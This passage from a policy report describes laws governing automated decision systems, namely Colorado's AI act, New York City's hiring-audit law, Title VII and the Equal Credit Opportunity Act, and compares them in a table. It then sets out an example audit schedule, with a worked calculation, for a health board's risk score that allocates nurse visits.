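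The Colorado General Assembly also divided responsibility for discrimination between developers and deployers. Courts must allocate fault according to each one's share, and a developer is not liable under the law for uses it did not intend, market or agree to. A contract cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination. This gives both companies a reason to record the permitted uses before launch.

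Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and asks for a grace period of at least 12 months. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still expected the law to start on January 1, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.

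New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that rely heavily on an automated hiring tool to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median. The law sets no pass mark and does not require auditors to check whether the people selected did the job well. An audit may also pool several employers' data, which could hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as the overall figures did in the pymetrics study.

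Compliance seems poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

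Federal hiring law applies whether or not an employer uses a model. Under Title VII, if a test screens out one racial group more than another, the employer must show that the test is related to the job, and job performance data can help show this. The adverse impact in some of the pymetrics positions therefore does not prove that the employers broke the law, since some may have been able to justify the test. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give adverse impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

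The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Its main regulation lets a scoring system use an applicant's age only if the lender periodically revalidates the system, which comes close to requiring a calibration audit. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed ending claims based on unequal effects alone, so an auditor should check which version of the regulation was in force on the date of each decision. Compliance is hard to measure for consumer loans other than mortgages because lenders generally may not ask those applicants their race.

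None of these laws requires an institution to measure whether its decisions help or harm each group.

| Law | Checks on the model | Checks on decisions | Checks on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Provider monitors performance | Deployer monitors use | Only as needed to judge performance |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No testing; developer discloses limits and updates | Human review of individual cases on request | None |
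| New York City | Yearly comparison of selection or scoring rates | Only as far as the tool makes the selection | None |
| Title VII | Evidence that a test is job-related, if challenged | Selection rates by group, if challenged | Job performance, as possible evidence |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Periodic revalidation if the system scores age | Ban on discrimination, but no routine test | Repayment, as part of revalidation |

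### An audit schedule for the nurse visits

The health board could divide the work as follows.

| When | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Practice managers | Count visits due, offered and completed at each score, for thin and full records |
| Every month | Board's analyst | Compare cancellations at equal scores, and update the monitor of admissions |
| Before any model update | Developer | Score the 100 invented records with both versions and report the differences |
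| Before any change of threshold | Board | Count who would gain and lose visits in each group, then approve or refuse |
| 15 months after scoring | Board's analyst | Compare admissions with the baseline, allowing three months for late records |
| Every two years | Outside auditor | Combine both years' data, estimate untreated risk and the effect of visits, and recommend whether to keep, repair or withdraw the score |

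Two years of data let the outside auditor detect smaller changes. If nurses are scarce, the board can assign places by lottery so that the auditor can also estimate the effect of the visits.

Suppose the first yearly comparison finds 90 admissions among the 200 patients with thin records who scored 50%, where the baseline predicted 50. The weekly counts show that nurses visited only 40 of the 200 patients. With so few visits, the baseline would predict 10 admissions among those 40 and 80 among the other 160, or 90 in total. The score and the visits are both working as intended, and the board needs to get nurses to the other 160 patients.
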